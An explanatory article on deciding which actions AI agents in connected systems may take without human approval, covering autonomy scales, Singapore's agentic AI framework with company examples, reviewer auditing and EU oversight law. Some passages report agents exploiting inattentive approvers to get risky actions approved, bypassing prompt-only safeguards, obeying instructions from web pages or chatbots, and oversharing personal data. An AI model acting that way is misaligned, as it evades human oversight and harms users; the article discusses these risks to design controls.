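# Deciding which actions AI may take without human review in connected systems

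## Connected systems and the degrees of machine autonomy

A connected system is a set of sensors, software and machines that exchange data over a network, so that a decision in one part changes what happens in another. Examples include the heating of an office block, a power station, an insulin pump with its glucose sensor, and a fleet of driverless taxis. For a long time the software in such systems either followed fixed rules or showed figures to a person, who then acted on them. Increasingly, an AI system both makes the decision and sends the command. The term *artificial intelligence of things* (AIoT) refers to networked devices whose data an AI system uses to make decisions, which it may also carry out. The computers and controllers that run physical processes such as power, water and manufacturing are called *operational technology* (OT).

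Once software can act, someone must decide which of its actions need a person's consent and what should happen when a case arises that it cannot handle. System owners make these decisions every day, and governments have begun to write rules for them. Much of the vocabulary is older than today's AI, and part of it comes from engineers who wanted to work on the sea floor without sending a diver.

### One turn of the control loop

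A control loop is a repeating cycle in which a system takes a reading, makes a decision, sends a command to a machine, and takes a new reading that reflects the command. For example, a sensor on the third floor of an office building measures 18.2 °C on a winter morning. Software compares the reading with the target of 21 °C, computes how far to open the valve that feeds hot water to that floor's radiators, and sends the figure over the network to a small motor that turns the valve. Five minutes later the sensor measures 18.6 °C, and the software uses that reading for its next decision.

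The loop corrects many of its own errors, because the sensor soon detects the extra warmth when a valve opens too far, but it does not correct a bad reading. If someone leaves a window open beside the sensor, the software will keep heating a floor that is already too hot everywhere else. The error also affects the other floors, because they share the boiler that supplies the extra hot water.

AI changes the decision step of the control loop. A plain thermostat applies one rule that anybody can state, whereas a learned model may combine the weather forecast, the number of people expected and the price of gas, and start the boiler at five in the morning for reasons the caretaker cannot see from the controls. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe this as the main break in the history of automation, between earlier machines whose logic an operator could follow and newer ones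 that derive decisions from data, often opaquely and faster than a person can react.

A person can oversee the system at several points in the control loop. *Human in the loop* means a person must approve an action before it happens. For example, the valve moves only after the caretaker presses a button. *Human on the loop* means the system acts alone while a person watches and can intervene. A person can also audit the log later, perhaps every Monday, and change the settings if last week's decisions look wrong.

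A valve that moves every five minutes moves 288 times a day, so a building with forty such valves would need 11,520 approvals a day if a person had to approve every movement. Watching takes less effort, but it prevents harm only if the watcher can notice a fault and act in time. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs like the watcher's, with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". The Monday audit takes the least effort and can prevent another burst pipe, but it comes too late to prevent Friday's.

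### Ten levels and four stages

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. An operator on the surface sees poorly through murky water and may receive images late, so it helps if a computer can finish small jobs alone. One experimental arm at MIT in those years could take a nut off a bolt. It gave the nut half a turn, pulled, measured the resistance and repeated this until the nut came free. The operator could take over at any time by pulling on the control stick.

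Sheridan and Verplank divided how much of a job the computer does alone into ten levels. The best-known version of their scale is in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). Here is that version, with the office building as the example.

| Level | What the computer does | In the office building |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The caretaker reads the thermometers and sets every valve |
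| 2 | Lists all the options | A screen shows every possible valve setting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows three settings |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows one setting, which the caretaker may ignore |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The valve moves after the caretaker presses a button |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The valve moves in ten minutes unless the caretaker cancels |
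| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The valve moves and a message follows |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The movement appears in a log that the caretaker can open |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The software reports only the movements it classes as unusual |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person | The caretaker gets no messages and has no controls |

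The seemingly small step from level 5 to level 6 matters a good deal because it lets the system act when the caretaker doesn't respond. If the caretaker has fallen asleep, for example, the action goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5.

A single ladder of autonomy is too simple because most systems are on several rungs at once. In the office building, the sensors take readings and the software forecasts the temperature automatically, but the caretaker still approves every change. An older building next door might automate different steps, with software choosing all the settings and a worker going to the basement to apply them with a wrench.

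Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split the work into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and rated each separately, from fully manual to fully automatic. The first building rates high on every stage except choosing an action. The older building rates high on that stage and low on carrying the action out. In their view, automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. Their 2000 paper recommends that designers set the level for each stage by looking first at how automation affects the performance of the people who work with it, and then at how reliable it is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

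The split matters for anyone who writes approval rules because such a rule applies to the choice of action, but the person who approves the action sees only what the earlier automated stages have gathered and computed. A caretaker who approves a setting based on a bad reading is only formally in control.

Critics still object that a scale of automation levels assumes more automation must mean less human control, when a good design might increase both. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone had expected. People still went on creating such scales, and the best-known one for cars, SAE J3016, is now a basis for regulation.

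### Roles for the user of an agent

An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools or devices. The old scale is awkward to apply to agents because a single request may set off hundreds of actions of different kinds. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user. They describe five levels, each named after the role left to the user, and illustrate them all with one imagined request for a report on the economic effects of generative AI in the United States.

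As an *operator* (level 1), the user plans the work and the agent helps on demand, with a summary or a suggested search. As a *collaborator* (level 2), the user shares the planning and the work with the agent, can edit anything it produces, and can take over at any time. For example, when the agent runs into a paywall, it reports this and the user decides to skip the article. As a *consultant* (level 3), the user provides preferences and expertise when the agent asks, but the agent leads. The user can pause it and request changes but may be unable to take over. The agent contacts an *approver* (level 4) only when it cannot continue alone, because it needs a password, has reached a dead end or needs a signature for a consequential action. An *observer* (level 5) can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

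Feng and colleagues mainly argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy. A very capable agent can still stop before each step, and a weak one can run unattended if its task is simple enough. This seems right, and it removes the common excuse that a system acts alone because it has become clever enough. The five roles remain a proposal. Feng and colleagues illustrate them and sketch a way to measure them, but report no trial with users.

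They also give a reason not to overstate the difference between levels 4 and 5. Suppose one agent can earn money on its own and another needs its user to click "approve" first. If the user always clicks, the two carry much the same risk, because an approval step adds safety only to the extent that the approver might refuse.

Scales of AI autonomy can use the same term for different roles. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues on which the "consultant" is the AI, at a low level where it contributes only when a person calls on it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the user, and the agent takes the initiative. A manager who hears that a product works "at consultant level" can't tell how autonomous it is without knowing whether the consultant is the AI or the user.

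### What a system can do, and how freely it does it

All these scales measure how far a system acts without a person, not how much it can do. Feng and colleagues call the first *autonomy* and the second *agency*, which they define as the capacity to carry out intended actions. The available tools limit an agent's agency. An agent that can use only a calculator, but runs all day in the background with nobody watching, has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

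The office building can illustrate all four combinations. If the software controls a single valve and must wait for the caretaker's approval, it has a narrow range of actions and little freedom, and the worst it can do is propose a bad setting. If it no longer needs approval, its range is just as narrow but its freedom is nearly complete. It is then an ordinary thermostat, which people use at home without concern.

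In the next case, the software controls every valve, the boiler, the ventilation, the gas supply and the account that pays for the gas, but the caretaker must still approve its actions. It has a wide range of actions and little freedom, and safety depends heavily on whether the caretaker reads the requests. If the approvals are removed here too, one bad forecast can freeze the pipes and empty the account overnight. The thermostat and this last system would rate about the same on the 1978 scale, so the level of autonomy alone is a poor guide to danger. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, adopts the five user roles and calls for stricter controls at the higher levels. That is sensible as long as the range of actions is rated separately.

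*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) builds the separation into a permission system. A list sets which actions an agent may take part in, and a separate grade, from A0 to A4, sets how independently it may proceed. An A1 agent may only analyse and propose. An A2 agent may take a consequential action once a person or an equivalent outside check has confirmed it, and an A3 agent may do so without that confirmation, within fixed bounds. An A4 agent may also delegate part of its authority to agents below it. The 1978 scale, which covers one person and one computer, has no level for such delegation.

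A sensible level of autonomy for an agent may no longer be appropriate when the range of things it can do changes. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a specified set of tools in a specified environment. A developer who gave the agent a new tool for altering a database would have to renew the certificate, because the agent would meet more situations in which it ought to ask a human.

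### Drawing the line

*Operating limits* are the range of conditions and settings within which a system may act alone, such as room temperatures between 16 and 23 °C and boiler water no hotter than 70 °C. The *action boundary* separates the actions a system may take alone from those that need a person's approval or are forbidden. Heating software might be free to move valves, need approval to shut off a whole floor, and be forbidden to disable the frost protection. An *approval gate* is a point at which the system must stop until a person approves or rejects the proposed action. A request to shut off the fourth floor for the weekend goes to the caretaker's phone, and the radiators stay on unless she approves it.

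Liu and Xu propose setting the boundary by risk. AI would decide alone in routine work such as data entry, propose actions under human supervision where the risk is moderate, and leave the decision to a person where the stakes are high, as in robotic surgery. A heating engineer can quickly write such a list, but it is much harder to write one for an agent with a web browser, because nobody can list the agent's possible actions in advance. Feng and colleagues consider how an agent can reliably recognise consequential actions an open problem. If an agent fails to recognise one, it will take the action without human review.

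Risk depends partly on *reversibility*, which is how fully and easily someone can undo an action. Overheating a room wastes only some gas, and the room cools within the hour, but a burst pipe can ruin the carpets permanently. Reversibility also depends on conditions. Closing a valve for the night is easy to reverse in October but may not be in a hard frost, when pipes can freeze and burst, so a rule that lists commands without conditions will sometimes permit or block the wrong ones.

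An *exception* is a situation that the system is not allowed to handle alone or cannot handle alone. For example, two sensors on the fourth floor differ by nine degrees on a January night, and the software cannot determine which is wrong. *Escalation* passes the exception to a person with the authority to decide it, such as an engineer on call. *Fallback* is what the system does when it cannot continue or nobody answers. Here, after twenty minutes without a reply, it moves the valve to a preset half-open position, which wastes gas but keeps the pipes from freezing. An *override* is a person's reversal or replacement of an automated action, as when the engineer sets the valve herself. Liu and Xu insist that an override must take effect. The engineer has no control over the valve if the software returns it to its own setting five minutes later.

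These arrangements all assume that the person pays attention. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little checking, which can happen even with a single message. For example, the software marks the colder sensor as probably faulty, and the engineer confirms this from her bed without checking a third thermometer, although the sensor was right and a window was open. *Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention that comes from answering many requests, as when the caretaker reads the first request of the evening closely but just taps "yes" to the fortieth. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers may rubber-stamp requests in this way and, worse, that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's might exploit the inattention to get risky actions approved.

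*Trust* is a person's reported attitude toward a system, and *reliance* is their actual use of it. The two can easily differ. A tenant may say in a survey that she trusts the new heating but still keep an electric heater under her desk. Her neighbour may distrust the heating but rely on it every day because the building has no other.

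## Singapore's framework for organisations that deploy AI agents

A company that deploys an AI agent has to turn ideas such as the action boundary and the approval gate into permissions, approvers and tests. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is a guide to doing this from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the country's digital industries. IMDA published it in January 2026, released version 1.5 on 20 May after feedback from more than sixty companies, and updated it on 5 June. The framework covers agents that run on generative AI models, whether a company builds or buys them, and includes short accounts by companies of how they applied parts of the advice.

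The framework is guidance, not law. At its launch in Davos, the digital minister, Josephine Teo, said it was "too early" to determine how to assign liability for an agent itself, according to The Business Times' *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents*. She added that consumer protection law applies regardless of how a company provides its service. In October, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026) reported that the ministry was reviewing its safeguards. A month later, the government was still developing safeguards and standards with industry and regulators, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026).

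A company can follow the framework step by step by rating the risk, limiting what the agent can do, naming the people accountable, deciding where the agent needs human approval, testing the agent, releasing it gradually and monitoring it. If monitoring reveals anything unusual, the company rates the risk again.

### Rating the risk

IMDA treats risk as a combination of impact (how bad a failure would be) and likelihood (how probable it is). It lists five factors that affect impact:

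- how much error the work tolerates
- whether the agent can see sensitive data
- whether it can reach external systems
- how wide its range of actions is, and whether it can change data or only read it
- how easily someone can undo its actions

An agent can move a meeting it booked on the wrong day, but nobody can reliably recall an email sent to a customer. Some actions, such as agreeing to a contract or a sale, also create obligations that remain after someone corrects the database.

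Another five factors affect likelihood: the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task, its exposure to external systems, whether an outside supplier is involved, and the complexity of the whole system. External systems count twice because an agent with web access can both leak data to outsiders and pick up hostile instructions from a web page. IMDA recommends *taint tracing*, in which engineers map every route that untrusted data could take through the system.

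IMDA gives no weights or numerical scale, so two careful companies could rate the same agent differently. It says that a company may decide not to use an agent after rating it, because ordinary software with fixed rules does some jobs better.

### How Dayos sorted its IT tickets

Dayos, a Singapore company that sells software for automating office work, replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. The company's account, which IMDA includes in the framework, says the change took 45 days and cut licence costs by $121,000 a year. The agent reads every IT request from employees, works out how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person.

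Before the launch, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake by the agent would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores put each type into one of three tiers.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Typical tickets | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolves the ticket with the user, without an engineer |
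| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Updates to the chart of accounts, corrections to data mappings, failed connections between systems | Diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Releases of software to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

In tier 1, the agent proposes a solution, the user confirms it or objects, and the agent adjusts until it can close the ticket. It also records its reasoning and a confidence score, and a reviewer audits a sample of these records biweekly. In tier 2, the agent checks the logs, queries the connected systems and writes a summary of the probable cause with a proposed fix, which a qualified engineer must approve before anything changes. Dayos says it will reconsider some tier 3 actions once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection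 have worked in real environments.

The scheme is sensible in outline, since engineers spend their attention on the tickets where a mistake would do the most harm, but tier 1 has a weakness. An employee who asks for access to a folder can tell whether the access works, but she is a poor judge of whether she should have it. An administrator can withdraw the access later, but she may already have read the files, and the audit might never sample her ticket. Access requests also resemble the permission changes in tier 3, so the tier a request is assigned to depends largely on how the agent interprets the ticket.

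None of the three questions covers how likely the agent is to make a mistake, which is half of IMDA's definition of risk. Dayos sells the platform on which the agent runs, and it reports no error rates, audit findings or count of the fixes its engineers rejected. Its account is therefore useful mainly as a worked example of how to draw an action boundary.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

IMDA advises companies to give an agent only the tools and data that its task requires, a principle that security engineers call *least privilege*. For example, a coding assistant that already has the current software manuals may not need to search the web. A company can also make the agent follow a written procedure and run risky work in a closed environment to contain any faults.

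Wherever possible, IMDA prefers hard limits on what an agent can do to written instructions. If a company only tells an agent not to use the payments tool, the language model may lose track of that instruction in a long task, or a hostile message may cause it to disobey. If the company withholds the tool, the agent cannot call it at all. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" safeguards that exist only in its prompt.

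Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, describes hard limits on its payroll agent. Each month, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies the employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates and expense limits that apply, and the most it may transfer from the bank. Secure hardware checks each action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The hardware also keeps salaries and bank details away from the agent, which receives only reference numbers. The agent could still miscalculate someone's pay, but the transfer can't exceed the month's transfer limit.

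Other companies limit the agent's role. At Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, agents read clients' tax filings and property documents and draft a memo on the source of their wealth. They start only when a set workflow triggers them, and they make no decisions about clients. The drug maker MSD uses many third-party products that come with their own agents. By default, MSD confines each agent to the product it came with, because the supplier may have tested the agent thoroughly there but not across MSD's other systems.

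IMDA's rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Otherwise, an employee who is not allowed to open the salary database could have an agent read it. Each agent should have its own identity in a central register, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, so that each log entry can be traced to someone.

### Who answers for the agent

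IMDA says that organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. Under its suggested division of duties, senior leaders decide what the company may use agents for and how staff should escalate problems. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents. Security teams set minimum protections and attack the system to find weaknesses, and users follow the usage policy and report faults.

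PwC Singapore's account describes one way to divide responsibility for three agents that draft sections of internal reports. A use-case owner answers for responsible use and must ensure that people oversee the application. A risk team advises on controls, and the technical team that built the application monitors it and manages updates. Subject specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it.

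Responsibility is harder to divide when a company buys its agent, because the supplier may disclose little about how the agent works. IMDA recommends setting out each side's obligations in the contract and asking the supplier for logs of the agent's actions and credentials specific to each agent. If the supplier can't provide these, the company should consider another product or keep the agent away from sensitive data.

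Naming an accountable person achieves little if that person cannot judge the agent's work. IMDA gives the example of people who have an agent write software but lack the engineering knowledge to check it. It also warns that agents may take over the entry-level tasks that teach new staff their trade. After a few years, a company may have approvers who have never done the work they approve, and nobody who can take over when the agent fails.

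### Four reasons to stop and ask

IMDA gives four triggers for human approval. The first is high stakes, as when an agent is about to edit sensitive data, make a final decision in healthcare or law, or do something that may create liability. The second is irreversibility, which covers permanent deletion, payments and outgoing messages. The third is atypical behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's job or picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. The fourth is a limit set by the user, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount.

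A company can list high-stakes and irreversible actions in advance. To detect atypical behaviour, it needs a record of normal behaviour and software that compares each action with that record. The effort is worthwhile because detection can stop an action that nobody thought to list. But it misses harmful actions that look ordinary, such as a payment of the usual size to a fraudster, so the company also needs the list.

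Taken literally, the irreversibility trigger would require human review of every outgoing email. A company whose agent answers thousands of customers a day would have to narrow it, perhaps to messages that promise money or contain personal data. IMDA leaves such choices to the company.

The framework says a request for approval should be short and make the risk clear, without pages of logs. A choice of "approve" or "reject" is enough for access to a database, but a reviewer who sees a whole plan should be able to edit it. For high-risk actions, the company can require the reviewer to give a written reason for the decision.

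Tencent applies some of this in CodeBuddy, an agent that writes and runs code. By default, CodeBuddy can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them, which lasts for one session. Approval to run a command can last for a whole project. CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language, for example by telling the developer that a database backup will copy and compress the data without changing the original. It also checks for commands that resemble an approved one but do something extra. If a developer has approved a command that fetches documentation, and a later version also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can request approval again. This check is important because lasting approvals reduce the number of requests but also cover uses the developer has not seen.

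### When nobody answers

IMDA recommends denying an action by default when supervisors are unreachable or when an agent attempts a new kind of action that the company has no approval policy for.

IMDA does not argue for this rule, but there are clear reasons for it. A company can usually carry out a refused action later, but it may never recover a mistaken payment or a deleted file. If silence counted as consent, as at level 6 of the 1978 scale, actions would also go ahead without review whenever the messaging system was down, and an attacker could get an action through just by keeping the approver from answering.

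Denying an action by default can also cause harm. If heating software needs approval to open a valve during a hard frost and the caretaker does not answer, the pipes may burst. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave both copies unusable. For such cases, the company needs a fallback it has chosen and tested beforehand, such as opening the valve halfway. IMDA mentions fallback solutions for catastrophic malfunctions but doesn't explain what denial by default should mean when inaction causes harm.

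In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) proposes a stricter system in which high-risk actions stay blocked until independent sources confirm that certain conditions hold. The agent first declares its intended action and receives a unique identifier for the request. It then collects signed statements from separate systems. Each statement confirms one set of facts, refers to the identifier and soon expires. A central hub checks the signatures and applies a fixed rule. Before a software release, for example, the hub might require that the tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code, that two reviewers approved the release, and that a scan found no serious vulnerabilities. If a statement is missing, forged or out of date, the action stays blocked.

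This spares people from confirming facts that a machine can check more reliably. However, Salfeld-Nebgen has built only a proof of concept, and the hub can verify who signed a statement but not whether it is true. The company must still decide which actions count as high-risk.

### Checking the reviewers

IMDA advises companies to guard against approval fatigue by auditing the reviewers as well as the agent. Version 1.5 added two measures, the *override rate* (how often reviewers reject or change the agent's actions) and response time. A low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, and very quick responses may be a sign of automation bias or fatigue. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

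All of these measures are ambiguous. Reviewers could override 1% of an agent's actions because the agent makes a mistake in 1% of them and the reviewers catch every one, or because it makes a mistake in 5% and they catch only a fifth. A two-second approval may come from someone who isn't reading or from an expert who has seen the same request a hundred times. A reviewer whose decisions differ from everyone else's may be the only one paying attention.

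The company could tell the two departments apart by planting requests with a known error in the reviewers' queue and counting how many they reject. It would make sure that approving one by mistake has no effect. Careful reviewers would reject nearly all the planted requests, while those in the second department would reject about a fifth.

IMDA does not mention testing reviewers with planted errors. Its OpenClaw advice recommends attempting forbidden actions before launch, which tests whether the controls work but not whether reviewers are paying attention. The planted errors would need to resemble real ones, and the company would also need to count wrongful rejections, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

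### When review is worth its cost

Review takes time and delays useful work, so a company needs some way to decide which actions deserve it. A simple expected-cost rule uses four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *d* the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, and *r* the cost of reviewing one action, including the delay. Review prevents an average loss of *p* × *d* × *L* per action, so it pays when

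*p* × *d* × *L* > *r*

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent gets 1% of its actions wrong, each wrong action costs $1,000, and each review costs $5. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors saves an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $8 per action, which is more than the review costs. If the reviewer catches only 30%, the saving falls to $3, which is less than the review costs.

Without any review, the company would lose an average of $10 per action. With the careful reviewer, it pays $5 for the review and loses $2 to the errors she misses, or $7 in total. With the careless reviewer, it pays $5 and loses $7, or $12 in total, so it would be better off with no reviewer. The company breaks even if the reviewer catches half the errors.

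A modest number of planted errors, such as 50, is enough to tell these two reviewers apart. If a reviewer rejects 40 of the 50, the 95% confidence interval for her true catch rate is about 67% to 89%, entirely above the break-even point. If she rejects only 15, the interval is about 19% to 44%, entirely below it.

The rule also helps a company interpret its override rate. If every override is correct, the override rate equals *p* × *d*, so the company can multiply it by *L* to find what review saves. At a loss of $1,000 per error, review saves $10 per action in both of the imagined departments. But the override rate doesn't measure how many errors reviewers miss. They miss none in the first department, while in the second, missed errors still cost an average of $40 per action. If a manager ended review in the second department because its override rate was low, its losses would rise to $50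 per action.

In these terms, Dayos's questions about severity and reversibility concern *L*, and its question about the feasibility of oversight concerns *r*. To apply the rule, the company would also need to estimate the agent's error rate and how many errors its engineers catch.

A company applying the rule may count only its own losses and leave out those of its customers, and so review too little. The average loss can also be the same for many small losses as for one that would bankrupt the company, which may be worth guarding against even when the average doesn't justify review. Finally, *d* can change with the reviewer's workload. Each new approval gate gives the same reviewer more requests, and if she grows tired and catches fewer errors, the new gate makes all the others less valuable.

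### Testing and gradual release

Testing an agent before deployment can improve a company's estimate of its error rate. IMDA advises companies to test whether the agent completes its tasks, calls the right tools with the right inputs, handles errors, and follows procedure, including asking for approval when required. It recommends repeating the tests, because an agent may respond differently to the same input, and examining the whole sequence of steps as well as the result. If several agents work together, companies should also test them as a group.

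Google and three Singapore government agencies tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person would. In one trial, the agent helped people apply for social assistance. It often included personal details that the application did not need, and its logged reasoning showed that it sometimes considered them relevant or assumed it had to pass on everything it had. Testers could not have learned these reasons from the completed form alone. In another trial, the agent had to question third-party chatbots, and it sometimes opened arbitrary web addresses after a chatbot told it to.

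Official advice on such tests is still developing. In October 2026 IMDA announced a testing guide for agents and an accreditation scheme for companies that test AI, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

Tests cannot cover everything, so IMDA recommends releasing an agent gradually. A company can begin with experienced users, a few approved tools or low-risk systems. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, limited its coding assistants in all three ways. From October 2025 it offered them only to its own employees, only for less critical systems, and without connections to external tools. Meanwhile it built central logging and trialled a controlled way to connect such tools. The second phase was just beginning when IMDA published version 1.5. In that phase, GovTech planned to include developers in other agencies and then outside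 contractors.

GovTech also found that frequent approval requests burdened its developers. It now lets them use an agent inside a sandbox, a closed environment where the agent can run some commands without asking. This seems a better remedy for approval fatigue than telling developers to concentrate, because the sandbox limits the damage from a command nobody has read.

Once an agent is released, IMDA recommends logging its actions, protecting the logs from deletion, and deciding in advance how to respond to each type of alert. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, but a serious one might halt the agent until a person has looked into it. Changes to the system also need review, which may be a light check for a small prompt edit or a full review for a new model or a change in the agent's autonomy.

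### Relaxing approval as the record grows

In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) propose giving an agent more autonomy in four stages, moving it up only when it has demonstrated its reliability. At first the agent only advises. It then shares the planning and the work with people, later carries out limited tasks under their review, and finally acts more independently within set policies and under audit. Monitoring continues at every stage, and people can still intervene. The authors' example, an agent that answers customers' emails, illustrates the stages but does not test them.

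Some companies already expect to relax their controls in this way. Stability Solutions, which builds data verification systems, has employees vet outsiders' messages before they reach its public-facing agent. It expects this check to become unnecessary as the agent improves.

The proposal fits the expected-cost rule, because review is no longer worthwhile once the error rate is low enough. But Cheng and colleagues do not specify how long a record an agent needs, and the length depends heavily on how much harm an error would do.

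In the earlier example, the careful reviewer catches 80% of errors at $5 per review, and each error costs $1,000. Review costs more than it saves when the error rate is below 1 in 160. If the true rate were 1 in 160, the chance of 480 actions in a row without an error would be about 5%. A clean record of 480 actions is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is lower, provided that the actions are independent of one another. An agent that performs 100 actions a day could build that record in a week.

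Suppose an error costs $1 million and nothing else changes. Review is then worth its cost unless the error rate is below 1 in 160,000, and the same standard of evidence requires about 480,000 actions without an error. At 100 actions a day, that takes about 13 years. The company will almost certainly replace the underlying model in that time, and the old model's record may be weak evidence of how the new one will perform.

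A long record can also be misleading. If the company counts only the errors that reviewers caught, an agent with careless reviewers will seem to have an excellent record, so someone has to check outcomes afterwards, at least for a random sample of actions. The record should also cover the same kind of action under similar conditions. For example, a heating agent's faultless record from May to October doesn't show how it will handle frost. If the company removes the approval gate, it will no longer have reviewers' overrides as evidence, so it would do better to keep reviewing a random share of actions.

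For rare and severe errors, an ordinary operating record will seldom be enough to justify removing approval. Engineers can also simulate dangerous conditions thousands of times, even if they may arise only once a decade in real life, but the results are only as reliable as the simulation. It is often more practical to reduce the possible loss first with a hard limit, like the ceiling on Terminal 3's payroll transfers. If a company could cap the damage from any single action at $1,000, the agent would again need only about 480 clean actions.

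## What European law requires of human oversight

Singapore's framework is voluntary, but European Union law governs some of the same questions. The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that are made without real human involvement, and the Machinery Regulation covers machines that work unattended.

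A city's water network can illustrate all three. Suppose the water company installs an AI system that reads pressure sensors throughout the pipes and opens or closes motorised valves. It lowers the pressure at night to save electricity, and when a pipe bursts, it closes the valves on either side. If it closes a valve too fast, the pressure surge can burst the pipe, and if it lets the pressure drop too low, dirty groundwater can enter through leaks.

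### Which connected systems are high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways an AI system can be high-risk. It may be a product, or the safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU product law, as many medical devices do. Or it may be used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as screening job applicants. Annex III also covers AI systems that serve as safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, because their failure may endanger life and health on a large scale (*Recital 55* of the Act's preamble).

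In July 2026, lawmakers revised the AI Act's definition of *safety component* through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the new text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or better performance does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

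Under that last condition, the water company's valve controller would probably be a safety component because a wrong command could contaminate the drinking water. This would be true even if the supplier sold it as a way to improve performance by saving electricity.

The draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* mostly separate software that directly protects people or equipment from software that only informs. AI that adjusts traffic lights and an AI pressure sensor for drinking water are both high-risk. AI that only analyses traffic flow is not high-risk. Neither is a tool that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance, because separate safety systems keep working without it. The examples do not include a valve controller.

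The examples for electricity grids are harder to reconcile. Software that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns is high-risk, but software that detects anomalies for a human operator to check is not. The same product could fit both descriptions. In the second example, the human check is a reason to exempt the software, so the supplier would have no duty under the Act to make that check workable.

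The Commission's draft guidelines would narrow the category further. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that the draft covers only operators with "critical entity" status under a separate directive. The same valve controller could then be high-risk in the city but not in a small town whose utility lacks that status. Annex III contains no such condition. The guidelines are not binding, and the final version may define the category differently because the Commission published the draft in May, before lawmakers adopted the new definition.

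A utility might instead connect a general-purpose AI agent to its valves. If that use changed the agent from not high-risk to high-risk, the utility could take on the legal duties of the agent's supplier.

### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act requires the *provider* of a high-risk system, the company that develops it and supplies it under its own name, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five abilities that the provider must give the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

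| The overseer must be able to | In the water company's control room |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | The operator knows that the model has no data from a hard frost, and she can see when a sensor fails |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Her training includes burst alarms that looked certain and were wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether "burst, 70%" means that seven in ten such alarms are real |
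| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She reopens a valve, and the software leaves it open |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | One button stops the software and leaves the valves in positions that keep water flowing |

The duty concerning automation bias is the weakest of the five. The provider must help overseers remain aware of this bias, but Article 14 does not require evidence that awareness improves their checking.

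Reversing an output also may not undo its physical effects. The operator can reopen a valve in minutes, but if the pipe behind it has drained, the company may have to flush the pipe and test the water before anyone can drink it. The chance to stop such a command beforehand is therefore far more useful than the right to reverse it.

Reaching a safe state also takes some engineering. Cutting the power is usually enough for a saw. But if the water company's stop button closed every valve, hospitals would lose their supply, and if it froze a valve partway through an adjustment, the pressure might stay too low. The provider has to work out which valve positions are safe under different conditions and make sure the system can reach them after a fault.

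### Where the law requires approval

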